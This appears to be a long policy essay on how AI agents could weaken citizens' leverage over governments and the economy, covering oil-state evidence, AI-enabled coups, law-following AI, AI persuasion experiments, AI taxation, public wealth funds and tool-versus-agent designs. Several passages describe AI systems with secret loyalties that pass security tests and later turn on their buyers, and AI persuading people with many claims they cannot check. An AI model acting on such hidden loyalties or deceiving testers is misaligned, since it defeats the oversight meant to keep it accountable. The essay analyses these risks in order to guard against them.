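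Governments need officials to apply their laws, and those officials can use their own judgment. A benefits office might use a program that scores claims for the risk of fraud. The caseworker who reads the score can still telephone the claimant, accept a late form or decide that the score is wrong. If an agent collects the records, makes the decision and stops the payment, the caseworker has no chance to do any of this. Caseworkers may be prejudiced or take bribes, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government might be less corrupt and more efficient. But a government that wanted to punish a town for how it voted would need caseworkers to help, and they could refuse.

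Compliance is harder to see because it consists of things people don't do. Most taxpayers declare their income without being inspected, and most crowds go home when asked. A government with too few inspectors and police to force everyone to comply has to keep most people fairly willing. Agents that could check every tax return, or watch every street for signs of a protest, would make unwilling citizens easier to govern.

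A government that runs on AI agents still needs people to supply chips and electricity and to do the engineering. But it depends on far fewer people, and they may have little in common with the rest of the population.

### What oil states show

No country has yet lived on income from AI, so the nearest evidence comes from rentier states, which live mainly on a resource such as oil and depend little on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a state can gradually become less responsive to its people. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army.

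The political scientist Michael Ross tested this idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Across 113 states between 1971 and 1997, he found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere, after accounting for other differences between countries. He considered three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending might dampen demands for democracy, oil money might pay for more repression, and growth based on oil might fail to move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to precede democracy. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), a review of later research, Ross judged the evidence robust for petroleum in particular, which he said makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

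Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. Saudi Arabia relies more on oil than Denmark does, but the two also differ in their neighbours and centuries of their history, and any of these differences might explain why only Denmark is a democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on natural resources. They found no sign that greater dependence undermined democracy or made transitions to it less complete. In the published version (2011), they criticised earlier studies for covering short periods and for not accounting for lasting differences between countries that could explain the results.

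Haber and Menaldo use data going back to 1800 and models with country and year "fixed effects", which strip out whatever stays constant about a country and whatever affected all countries in the same year (Andersen and Ross 2012, *The Big Oil Change*). *The Big Oil Change* reanalyses the same data and reaches a different conclusion. According to its abstract, Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but there has been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. The paper's explanation is that foreign-owned firms took most of the profits from oil until governments in developing countries gained control of them in the 1970s. An average over two centuries can easily hide an effect that began so late.

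Andersen and Ross's explanation is plausible, and it fits the theory better than a constant effect would, because oil cannot free a ruler from depending on taxpayers until he receives the money from it. But they proposed it after seeing Haber and Menaldo's results, and much else changed in the 1970s. Most studies on both sides also measure how democratic a country is on a scale, which doesn't settle whether oil makes a country less likely to be a democracy at all.

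If the explanation is right, the effect of AI income will depend on which governments can collect it. Carvalho expects a few companies in the United States and China could dominate the industry worldwide. Their home governments could tax them heavily or absorb them, and would then resemble oil states after 1980. Most other governments would lose wage taxes and gain little in return. They might depend on foreign AI companies instead of their citizens, so they would not necessarily become more attentive to their citizens. Carvalho warns that these companies could launch "the equivalent of national strikes" on countries by denying them access to critical systems.

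The comparison with oil states may understate the danger from AI agents, because an oil state still has to hire people as soldiers, police and clerks, while agents could replace these workers as well as the taxpayers. The comparison may also overstate the danger to established democracies. Ross considers it a robust finding that oil helps dictators stay in power, but this does not show that an established democracy will decay when its income changes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. The oil evidence therefore gives most cause for concern about countries whose rulers already answer to few people.

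### Orders that people can refuse

A government with oil money can pay an army but cannot be sure that its soldiers will fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that needing human forces restrains a government. First, it cannot do too much harm to the people it recruits from, because its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, soldiers and police can refuse particular orders, either individually or as whole units.

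This restraint is stronger when a plan needs more people. Suppose a president loses an election and wants to stay in office. He needs officers to close the parliament, technicians to take broadcasters off the air, officials to change the count and clerks to keep paying everyone involved. If the plan needs 200 people and each is 99% likely to cooperate, the chance that all of them do is about 13%. If it needs 10 people, the chance is about 90%. These figures assume that each person decides independently. In practice, a soldier who expects everyone else to obey will find it hard to refuse alone, and one who sees others refusing may join them. Plotters can also replace a few people who refuse. But a large conspiracy can fail at many points, and each person who hears of it might warn someone.

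Tools somewhat reduce the number of people a government needs. With cameras and good software, one guard can watch a street that used to take ten, but he can still choose to ignore what he sees. If the president has agents that can do all 200 jobs, he only needs to persuade the people who control them. Two hundred people would each decide whether to obey this order, but if the agents are all copies of one model and its training leads one copy to obey, the rest probably will too.

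In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that once AI systems are more broadly capable than people, they would allow a very small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. The paper describes three routes. A head of state or a general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalty to themselves into AI systems, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn against the government that bought them. Or a few officials or executives could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in cyber attack, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

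In all three routes, power passes to the people who control the AI, not to the AI itself. Carvalho calls this kind of problem "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI". Research that makes AI systems more obedient to their principals therefore wouldn't prevent such a coup, and it might make one easier, since a plotter's main difficulty has always been finding enough obedient people.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about how one would work. The plotters would need agents good enough to replace soldiers and administrators in important places, including physical ones such as barracks and power stations. Those agents would also have to outmatch the agents of parliaments, courts, rival agencies and foreign governments. Davidson and colleagues address this second condition by proposing that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest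 systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Using several suppliers would restore some of the independence that 200 copies of one model lack.

### Constitutions that outlast their causes

Institutions persist for a time after the conditions that produced them change. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, but parties compete for them because they vote. Judges and civil servants have careers and convictions tied to the rules they apply. A democracy that no longer needed its citizens economically would still have these parties, judges and civil servants, along with a population that expected to be consulted. Citizens could use their votes to protect their position before it weakened.

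Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue while voters lose much of their influence over government. Politicians might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is, while other systems carry the laws out. Voters could still replace the politicians, but the replacements would consult the same systems. A government could also roll back civil liberties with fewer consequences if it needed less from the people who objected.

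The example of pensioners doesn't fully answer this, because workers have pensioner parents and expect to be old themselves. A whole population without economic leverage would have no such allies. Carvalho thinks that elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support public payments to displaced workers. He presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but bad enough to deserve attention. No one knows how long a constitution could hold out without economic support. Kulveit and colleagues say that investment in education and the rule of law in South Korea and Taiwan led toward democracy only after two generations. Decay might take as long, but those cases don't show that it would.

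### Agents that refuse illegal orders

If people protect a constitution by refusing illegal orders, designers could try to build the same refusal into the AI agents that replace them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their principals only within the law and refuse orders to break it. Earlier writers imagined translating a few laws into computer code. The paper notes that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so designers could align them with a much broader set, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It also proposes placing legal duties directly on the agents.

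Such agents could refuse illegal orders more reliably than people. A conscript may obey an illegal order because his officer threatens him or his family, but an agent would not face that pressure. Copied agents are dangerous because they all behave alike, but this would also help protect the constitution, since if one copy refuses to arrest legislators, the others should refuse too.

People who seize power seldom admit to breaking the law, so AI agents that refuse illegal orders may not stop them. Suppose a defeated president declares an emergency and orders the police's AI agents to detain opposition legislators, and his lawyers supply a memo saying that the decree allows it. If the agents defer to the government's lawyers, the safeguard fails when the country needs it most. If they apply the reading of the law that their developer trained into them, a private company has a veto over the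 state. Waiting for a court keeps the decision with a public body, but that works only if judges are independent and quick, and if the agents can recognise a genuine ruling.

A workable compromise might let agents act alone where the law is settled but require a court's approval before they use force against officials or interfere with an election. This would cause delays in real emergencies, and opponents of a legitimate government could exploit those delays by disputing every order. It would also not protect against bad laws. If the president's party controls parliament and legalises the arrests, a law-following agent will make them, whereas a human officer could still refuse because she thinks they are wrong.

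The governments that the proposal would restrain also have to adopt it. Legislators can best insist on this while the state still needs human soldiers and officials, because a leader who already has agents loyal to him has little reason to accept new ones that might refuse orders. Inspectors would then have to check the systems the state actually runs, since a model with a secret loyalty could behave lawfully in every test.

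### A proposal for four actors

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a constitutional framework that treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood. They propose this because some systems now screen job applicants, decide on loans and execute trades with little human involvement, and so have the kind of effects usually associated with organised institutions.

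They criticize the habit of governing AI by analogy. They say the European Union's AI Act treats AI variously as a product, as infrastructure and as an intermediary that passes on information. They compare this with Bitcoin, which US authorities have treated as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for market regulation. Each analogy helps regulators spot some problems, but regulators who rely on analogies tend to act after designers have made the important choices, and to treat harms as separate violations of individual rights.

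Instead of these analogies, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues trace how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four actors. They then draw on the separation of powers and federalism to propose a system with many centres of authority, in which checks and balances constrain all four actors. A product-safety regulator looking at the benefits office would ask whether the agent decides claims accurately. Someone taking the four-actor view would also ask who gained authority when the caseworker left. The agency and the company that trained the agent both gained authority, while claimants lost someone they could argue with.

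The analysis by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues helps find shifts in power that an accuracy test would miss, but finding a shift does not give anyone the power to reverse it. Separation of powers works partly because legislators and judges have their own reasons to defend their offices, and the means to do so. An AI system that faithfully follows its principal has no independent reason to check that principal. One that pursues its own ends might check the state, but people would then need a way to check the system. People have their own reasons to object, but a right to object is worth little unless they can withhold something or vote someone out. The analysis is also limited to liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers little to people whose rulers already concentrate power.

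### What elections ask of voters

If citizens' taxes and labour matter less, more of their influence has to come from their votes. Elections assume that voters, even without expertise, can judge for themselves what serves them, and that no single party can shift millions of those judgements at will. The reach of political persuasion has been limited because campaigns need people to do the persuading and can find only so many who are good at it and willing.

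*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can. In four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for that position, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

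The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a separate persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and canvassers hired from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. All the groups except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the positions and had about eight hours of paid research time.

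| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. Their disadvantage disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and cut its messages to human length. Unrestricted, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. It also made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the restrictions.

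The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at telling accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Voters in a democracy should be open to persuasion by plenty of good evidence, but these participants seem to have responded to the number of claims rather than their quality. Persuasion fell under the restrictions, which is strong evidence that speed and length matter. The role of the claims themselves is less certain because the experiment did not vary their number separately.

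The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They gave about 21 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. These are shifts on an agreement scale, so 1.9 points does not mean 1.9% of votes. The participants were paid to have a long conversation with a stranger, which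 most voters would avoid. But a campaign might need an effect to last only until polling day, and it could talk to the same voters many times. The experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap AI persuasion might help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals, or might put well-funded campaigns and states further ahead. Even if every party had the same model, its developer could favor some of them by deciding which positions the model will argue for. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not help much, since earlier research found that it did not make them less persuasive.

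Replacing people with AI also removes their chance to refuse. A campaign that wants to spread a lie through canvassers must find hundreds who are willing to repeat it, and some of them will quit or talk to a reporter. If the campaign uses AI agents instead, it needs only a model that will follow the instruction.

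## Ownership, taxation and redistribution as replacements for wages

People whose work no longer earns much could still live on a share of what machines produce. They might own the machines directly or through a public fund, or a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Any of these could replace wages, but replacing workers' leverage is harder. Employees have leverage because their employer loses output if they walk out. Refusing a government payment doesn't give people the same leverage, because it saves the government money.

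### A richer household with less influence

Suppose a household spends $100,000 a year in an economy where all buyers, including firms and AI systems, together spend $10 trillion. Its share of spending is 1 in 100 million. Some years later, its income and spending have doubled to $200,000, but total spending has grown to $200 trillion, so its share has fallen to 1 in 1 billion. If prices haven't changed, the household can buy twice as much as before, but it has suffered relative disempowerment, because its influence over what the economy produces has fallen by nine tenths.

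The household does worse with things whose supply can't grow, such as land. If every buyer spends the same fraction of its budget on land, each buyer's share of the land equals its share of total spending, so a household whose share of spending has fallen to a tenth can afford only 100 square metres instead of 1,000. Shortages like this could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. This would help show the household's loss of influence, which its income figures wouldn't show.

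### What a government could tax

According to Legal 500's *Why AI Demands A New Tax Conversation* (2026), roughly 75% of US federal tax revenue comes from taxing labour. A government that wanted to replace lost wages would therefore need new revenue just as its main source was shrinking. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) look for new sources of revenue at two stages of an AI transition.

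In the first stage, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of the output. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption, because the most a labour tax can raise shrinks toward zero as a share of output. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on the wealth people already hold. A consumption tax of t is equivalent to a rate of t/(1 + t) on wages and existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, $100 buys $80 of goods, the same as if the government took 20% of wages and existing wealth. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend.

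The government could return the money as a basic income, an equal cash payment to everyone without conditions. Suppose one household buys $20,000 of goods a year and another buys $180,000. At a 25% tax rate, they pay $5,000 and $45,000. If the government splits the $50,000 equally, each household receives $25,000, leaving the poorer one $20,000 better off and the richer one $20,000 worse off.

Other proposals tax AI more directly, for instance by charging for each token, the small unit of text that a language model produces. Korinek and Lockwood think a token tax suits services that people use themselves, such as an AI tutor for a family. If the tax also covered the window company's purchasing agent, it would raise the cost of making windows and discourage an efficient way of making them. Taxes on computing hardware or robots discourage investment in the same way.

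One can argue for such taxes while people still do much of the work. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Stiglitz suggesting that a tax on machines that displace workers can steer inventors toward tools that make workers more productive. The tax stops helping once labour has lost most of its value. Until then, it could keep firms dependent on their staff, preserving some of the workers' leverage, which a cash payment can't replace.

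A tax on AI profits works best if it falls on economic rents, meaning profits above the return investors need to fund a project. If investors would build a data centre for a return of 8% a year and it earns 30%, a government could in principle tax the extra 22 percentage points heavily and they would still build it. But some of that extra return may compensate investors for the risk of failure. Taxing successful projects heavily without giving relief for losses on failed ones would discourage investment.

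In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, autonomous AI systems also use a growing share of what they produce. If a data centre's earnings go into building more data centres, a tax on human consumption doesn't capture them. Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose an annual tax on AI capital. They treat this as a harvesting problem, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%.

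Suppose this capital is worth $100 trillion and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax pays people $4 trillion in the first year, and a 10% tax pays $10 trillion. The capital grows more slowly under the 10% tax, so after about 17 years the 4% tax pays more. But the 4% tax also leaves AI systems in control of four fifths of each year's growth. A tax that is best for people's consumption could therefore leave them with little influence.

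### Who would own the machines

A government could instead spread ownership of the machines. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect ownership to become extremely unequal without strong redistribution. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a worker can use only so many hammers. As the rich accumulated more hammers, each extra one earned less and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would remove this check on inequality.

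Most people would enter such an economy owning very little. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Companies may also do most of their growing while still private, when only founders, employees and large investors can own them.

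Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) discusses both this claim and the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero. Albrecht finds it hard to keep track of the separate questions involved, such as how fast equipment wears out, who actually pays a tax and, most importantly, how easily machines replace workers. Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share could even rise if some important work still needs people.

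Their capital tax also serves a different purpose from Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax. Suppose an investor has $10 billion, spends $10 million a year including tax and reinvests everything else. A 25% consumption tax takes $2 million a year from her, while her holdings and her votes in companies keep growing. A 2% tax on her capital takes $200 million. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would slow growth, but they consider the tax worthwhile because it keeps both income and "real power" widely spread.

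Korinek and Lockwood also see advantages in shared ownership, either through a public wealth fund or through "Universal Basic Capital", which gives each person a stake in AI companies. Shares work as insurance because they earn modest returns if AI stalls and probably much more if it displaces workers, which is when people would need the money. But people can sell shares and spend the proceeds. In a fully automated economy, a family that did this would have no wages to rebuild its savings, so Trammell and Patel suggest governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

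### What companies and governments have offered

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a US Senate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would impose a 50% tax, payable in new shares, on companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund, which would then own half the company. Seven commissioners, whom the president could remove only for cause, would vote the fund's shares and choose directors. With half the votes, the fund could block a proposal that needs a majority but couldn't pass one alone.

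Newsday reports that Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The bill defines AI companies broadly enough to include makers of chips, data centres and advanced robots, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists this breadth among the bill's practical problems. Mollenkamp, in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, considers the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

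AI companies have made smaller offers. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* (Hill and Menke) describes a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for six large companies to each give the government 5%, worth about $800 billion in total. If share prices rose by 10% a year, selling a tenth of the original shares each year would empty the fund in a decade and raise about $1.4 trillion, or roughly $400 a year per American.

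A windfall clause is a company's promise to share its profits if they become exceptionally large. Anthropic came close to making one in October 2026. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the company pledged 5% of its shares to a fund for public benefit. Its board could choose to add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline. The pledge needs shareholders' approval, and the company would wholly own the fund. The public might receive a lot of money but would have no claim to it and no vote on how to spend it. Elon Musk responded by promising one share of his company SpaceX to every American child, without giving details.

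Governments have done less than these proposals call for. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 US government deals for shares or rights to shares, including a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel. The legal authority for some of these deals is untested, and the government owns the shares, so citizens hold none directly. The United States has also created investment accounts for children, called Trump Accounts, and The National reports that the Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically. These accounts could hold shares in AI companies, but someone would first have to contribute the shares. Malaysia's prime minister has ordered a study of an AI wealth fund, but Lowyat.NET's *Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026) reports that the government has not explained how it would finance the fund or who would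 qualify.

### Whether owners keep control

All these ownership schemes assume that owners control what they own and can keep it. Millidge doubts this in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, citing the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. When it began, they held most of society's capital and controlled its politics, but within one or two centuries they were minor players at best, even in countries where nobody took their land by force.

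According to Millidge, landowners could predict a field's harvest, so they could charge a tenant nearly everything it earned beyond what he needed to live on. They couldn't predict what a factory on the same field might earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. Buying a little of everything would not have solved the landowners' problem, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily buy into. Index funds have the same weakness today, since they hold large established companies and miss most start-ups.

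If owners lose a fraction p of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, the losses compound, and they keep (1 − p)ⁿ of their original share after n rounds. A 1% loss per round leaves them about half after 69 rounds, while a 50% loss leaves less than 1% after seven. Millidge guesses that established owners capture less than half of the value that growth creates, but he gives no measurements, and the conclusion depends heavily on this number. Owners also have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about those companies than they do. Millidge expects this gap in knowledge to widen when AI systems run companies faster than shareholders can follow.

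One reply is that many aristocrats' descendants are still rich. Commenters on the essay object that this ignores the families that revolutions and land reforms ruined. Millidge agrees that people could become much wealthier even as their share shrinks, like the household whose income doubled.

A better reply, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is that everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers. Everyone would then earn the same return, which would stop newcomers from overtaking established owners but also preserve today's unequal shares of wealth. The argument fails if the best investments remain open only to the rich, as Trammell and Patel expect.

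The historical comparison is also imperfect, because the aristocrats lost their position to industrialists who could own property. Under current law, an AI agent's earnings belong to its principal, so what one person loses usually goes to another. Humanity as a whole would lose its capital this way only if AI systems could hold property, legally or in practice.

The strongest reply is that the aristocrats lacked loyal agents. One commenter imagines aristocrats whose share of the capital came with an equal share of the industrialists and workers, all wholly dedicated to enriching them. These aristocrats would have known as much as their rivals, and their managers would not have kept the gains. If AI agents serve the people they act for, owners could keep their position through rapid growth. But people would then depend on controlling their agents, and owning shares would be a poor substitute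 if that control failed.

### When agents invest for passive owners

Most small shareholders already leave decisions to professionals. Suppose a retired teacher has $300,000 in a fund and tells an AI agent to earn the best long-term return. The agent picks the companies and votes her shares, and agents inside those companies decide whom to hire and where to build. If a company's agent proposes to close the hospital in her town, she has a right to vote against it, but she would normally rely on her own agent to tell her about the vote.

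She can still sell her shares or switch agents, which gives her some control if rival agents make different choices. But if millions of owners give the same instruction and their agents reason alike, companies will pursue returns even where most of their owners would prefer something else. An agent could produce this result while following every instruction, because no one gave it any instructions about the hospital.

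An AI agent might also follow instructions to reinvest a fortune for centuries, with no living person able to change them. Trammell and Patel expect more of the wealthy to leave their money in trusts that restrict what heirs can spend, and they note that an AI may be easier to commit to a fixed policy than a person. US foundations must spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation earning 20% a year would still grow by about 15%. Trammell and Patel suggest imposing a spending requirement on individuals too, so that the most determined savers don't end up owning nearly everything.

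### When the state becomes the paymaster

Redistribution through the state avoids some of the problems of private ownership, but it makes people who no longer have power in the market depend on the state to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. The state gains leverage over its citizens because they need its payments and it no longer needs their taxes. Governments also face their own pressures to rely on AI, which could make them as unresponsive to their citizens as some oil states are.

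Suppose 1,000 people in a town each earn $50,000 from one of 200 employers. A mayor who wants to punish his critics would have to persuade many of those employers to fire them. If all 1,000 instead receive a basic income of $50,000 from one agency, he needs only someone at that agency who will suspend the payments, which makes his critics much easier to threaten.

A public fund may also make the government less willing to regulate AI. The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* relays an argument from The Guardian that the Norwegian wealth fund's stakes in oil companies made it harder for the government to push them toward greener policies. A government that paid its citizens from AI profits could face the same conflict, and so could the citizens, since a safety rule that delayed a product might reduce their next payment.

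Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that redistribution should get easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need high rewards to encourage work and voters find inherited wealth harder to justify than earnings. They also think societies could deliberately preserve democracy, much as people began going to gyms when their jobs no longer kept them fit. That hope is reasonable, but the people trying to preserve democracy would have lost their leverage.

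### How hard each design is to undo

A payment gives the state less leverage if officials can't easily stop it. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil-funded public fund for decades. According to the findings in the Sanders bill, the dividend fell about 70%, from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but legislators decide each year how much to pay out, so they can still cut residents' income sharply.

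The Sanders bill has a similar weakness. It would let Congress appropriate 5% of the fund's value each year, as it chose, for direct payments, health care, education, housing and other needs. The $1,000 payment would depend on a new vote every year. The commissioners would have more protection than the payments, since they would serve five-year terms and no more than four could belong to one party.

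Norway's oil fund is durable in a different way. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* contrasts Norway, which saved its oil money in a permanent fund, with Britain, which used its own for tax cuts. Hill and Menke report that the Norwegian fund holds $2.2 trillion and now contributes more to the national budget than oil does. Ending those contributions would leave a gap in funding for public services that every party would have to explain. But because the money goes through the budget, citizens depend on the politicians who write the budget.

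| Design | Source of money | Who must agree | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Taxes on consumption, AI profits or AI capital | A legislature, and often other countries | A later legislature cuts the payment |
| Public fund | Company shares or public revenue | A legislature, plus the companies if their gifts are voluntary | Legislators spend the fund or reduce its payouts |
| Individual shares | A tax paid in shares, public purchases or gifts | A legislature or the donors | The state seizes the shares, or people sell them |
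| Windfall clause | One company's shares or profits | Its board and shareholders | The company weakens its pledge or never earns enough to trigger it |

Shares held in people's own names are probably the hardest to take back as long as courts protect property, because a government would have to seize them from millions of owners. But each person's votes would count for very little unless owners found a way to vote together. A public fund can cast all its votes together, but whoever appoints its managers controls those votes. A country could combine the two by giving people shares they can't sell and letting them elect the body that votes those shares.

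### Capital that can leave

A country that taxes AI capital may lose it to other countries. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after around a decade. If it earns 100%, this takes a year. Automation would make moving easier, because robot factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers and might operate in international waters or space.

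A government can tax land and minerals without driving them abroad. But Trammell and Patel put natural resources at no more than about 5% of income. If income per person were $80,000, a 100% tax on resource income would provide only $4,000 a year for each person.

Governments can also charge companies for things they need locally. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. Under the version in *Progress*, the state would charge properly for scarce resources such as grid connections and keep a stake when companies profit from public data or investment. Malaysia already attaches conditions to foreign AI investment. Google agreed to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply as part of a $15 billion project there. These charges work only while the company has no equally good site elsewhere, so a country's leverage depends on the company's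 alternatives, just as a worker's leverage depends on the employer's.

Countries could remove the incentive to move capital to tax havens by agreeing to tax it at similar rates. Today, large economies can punish a tax haven at little cost to themselves because the haven has few workers and so produces little. If machines no longer needed workers, a small country with low taxes might attract enough capital to outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor agreements and make credible threats against countries that break them. An agreement would be easier to reach before any country had gained much from staying out.

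## Limiting and supervising what agents may do

Taxes and shares compensate people for work that agents have taken over. People could also try to keep control of the decisions. Developers might build AI only as tools, or companies might use agents and pay people to supervise them. The window company's buyer would still do the buying if she had a tool, with better software than before, while a supervised agent would do the buying and leave her to check its work.

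### AI that only advises

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for building AI as a tool rather than an agent in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He criticised a research group that expected advanced AI to act on goals of its own, with possibly disastrous results. Karnofsky pointed out that most software works more like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. Such a tool can work out the best action just as an agent would, then show it with its likely effects and some alternatives. If the hard part is the calculation, people could get much of the benefit of advanced AI without letting it act.

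The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. Having a person read and approve each recommendation takes time and money. Acting also makes a system more capable, because it can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run. A forecasting program that can email a supplier about a late shipment will make better forecasts than one that waits for somebody to enter the answer. A worldwide ban on agents would stop companies from using them to undercut each other, but everyone would still have to do without the better forecasts.

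K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) takes a middle course, arguing that developers could supply even very advanced AI as a set of bounded services, because customers usually want a particular job done within a budget and a deadline. The window company might buy separate services to forecast demand, find suppliers, draft offers and check invoices, while the buyer chooses between the plans they produce. The weakness is that the company's programmers could make each service's output start the next one, which would create the purchasing agent even though every service stays within its bounds.

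*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to have no goals. It would generate theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, indicating how uncertain each answer is. People could use it for research or to screen agents' actions. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes the screening use as a gatekeeper that would halt an action when the probability of harm exceeds a set threshold.

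That threshold has to reflect how many actions the agents take. Suppose a company's agents take 60,000 actions an hour and the gatekeeper allows any action with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm. Up to 60 harmful actions an hour could then get through even if every estimate is correct. A threshold of 1 in a million would reduce this to about one every 17 hours, but the gatekeeper would then have to estimate the chances of very rare events accurately. The gatekeeper would also restrain only the agents whose owners install it.

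Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much control people give them. They oppose the top level, where a system writes and runs its own code without limits set in advance, but see possible benefits at lower levels. As an example of what people contribute, they cite a false warning of a Soviet missile attack in 1980, which people caught by comparing one warning system with another. Commercial programming agents already write and run code, though usually within permissions that users can widen. A ban on the top level would therefore have to cover permissions as well as models.

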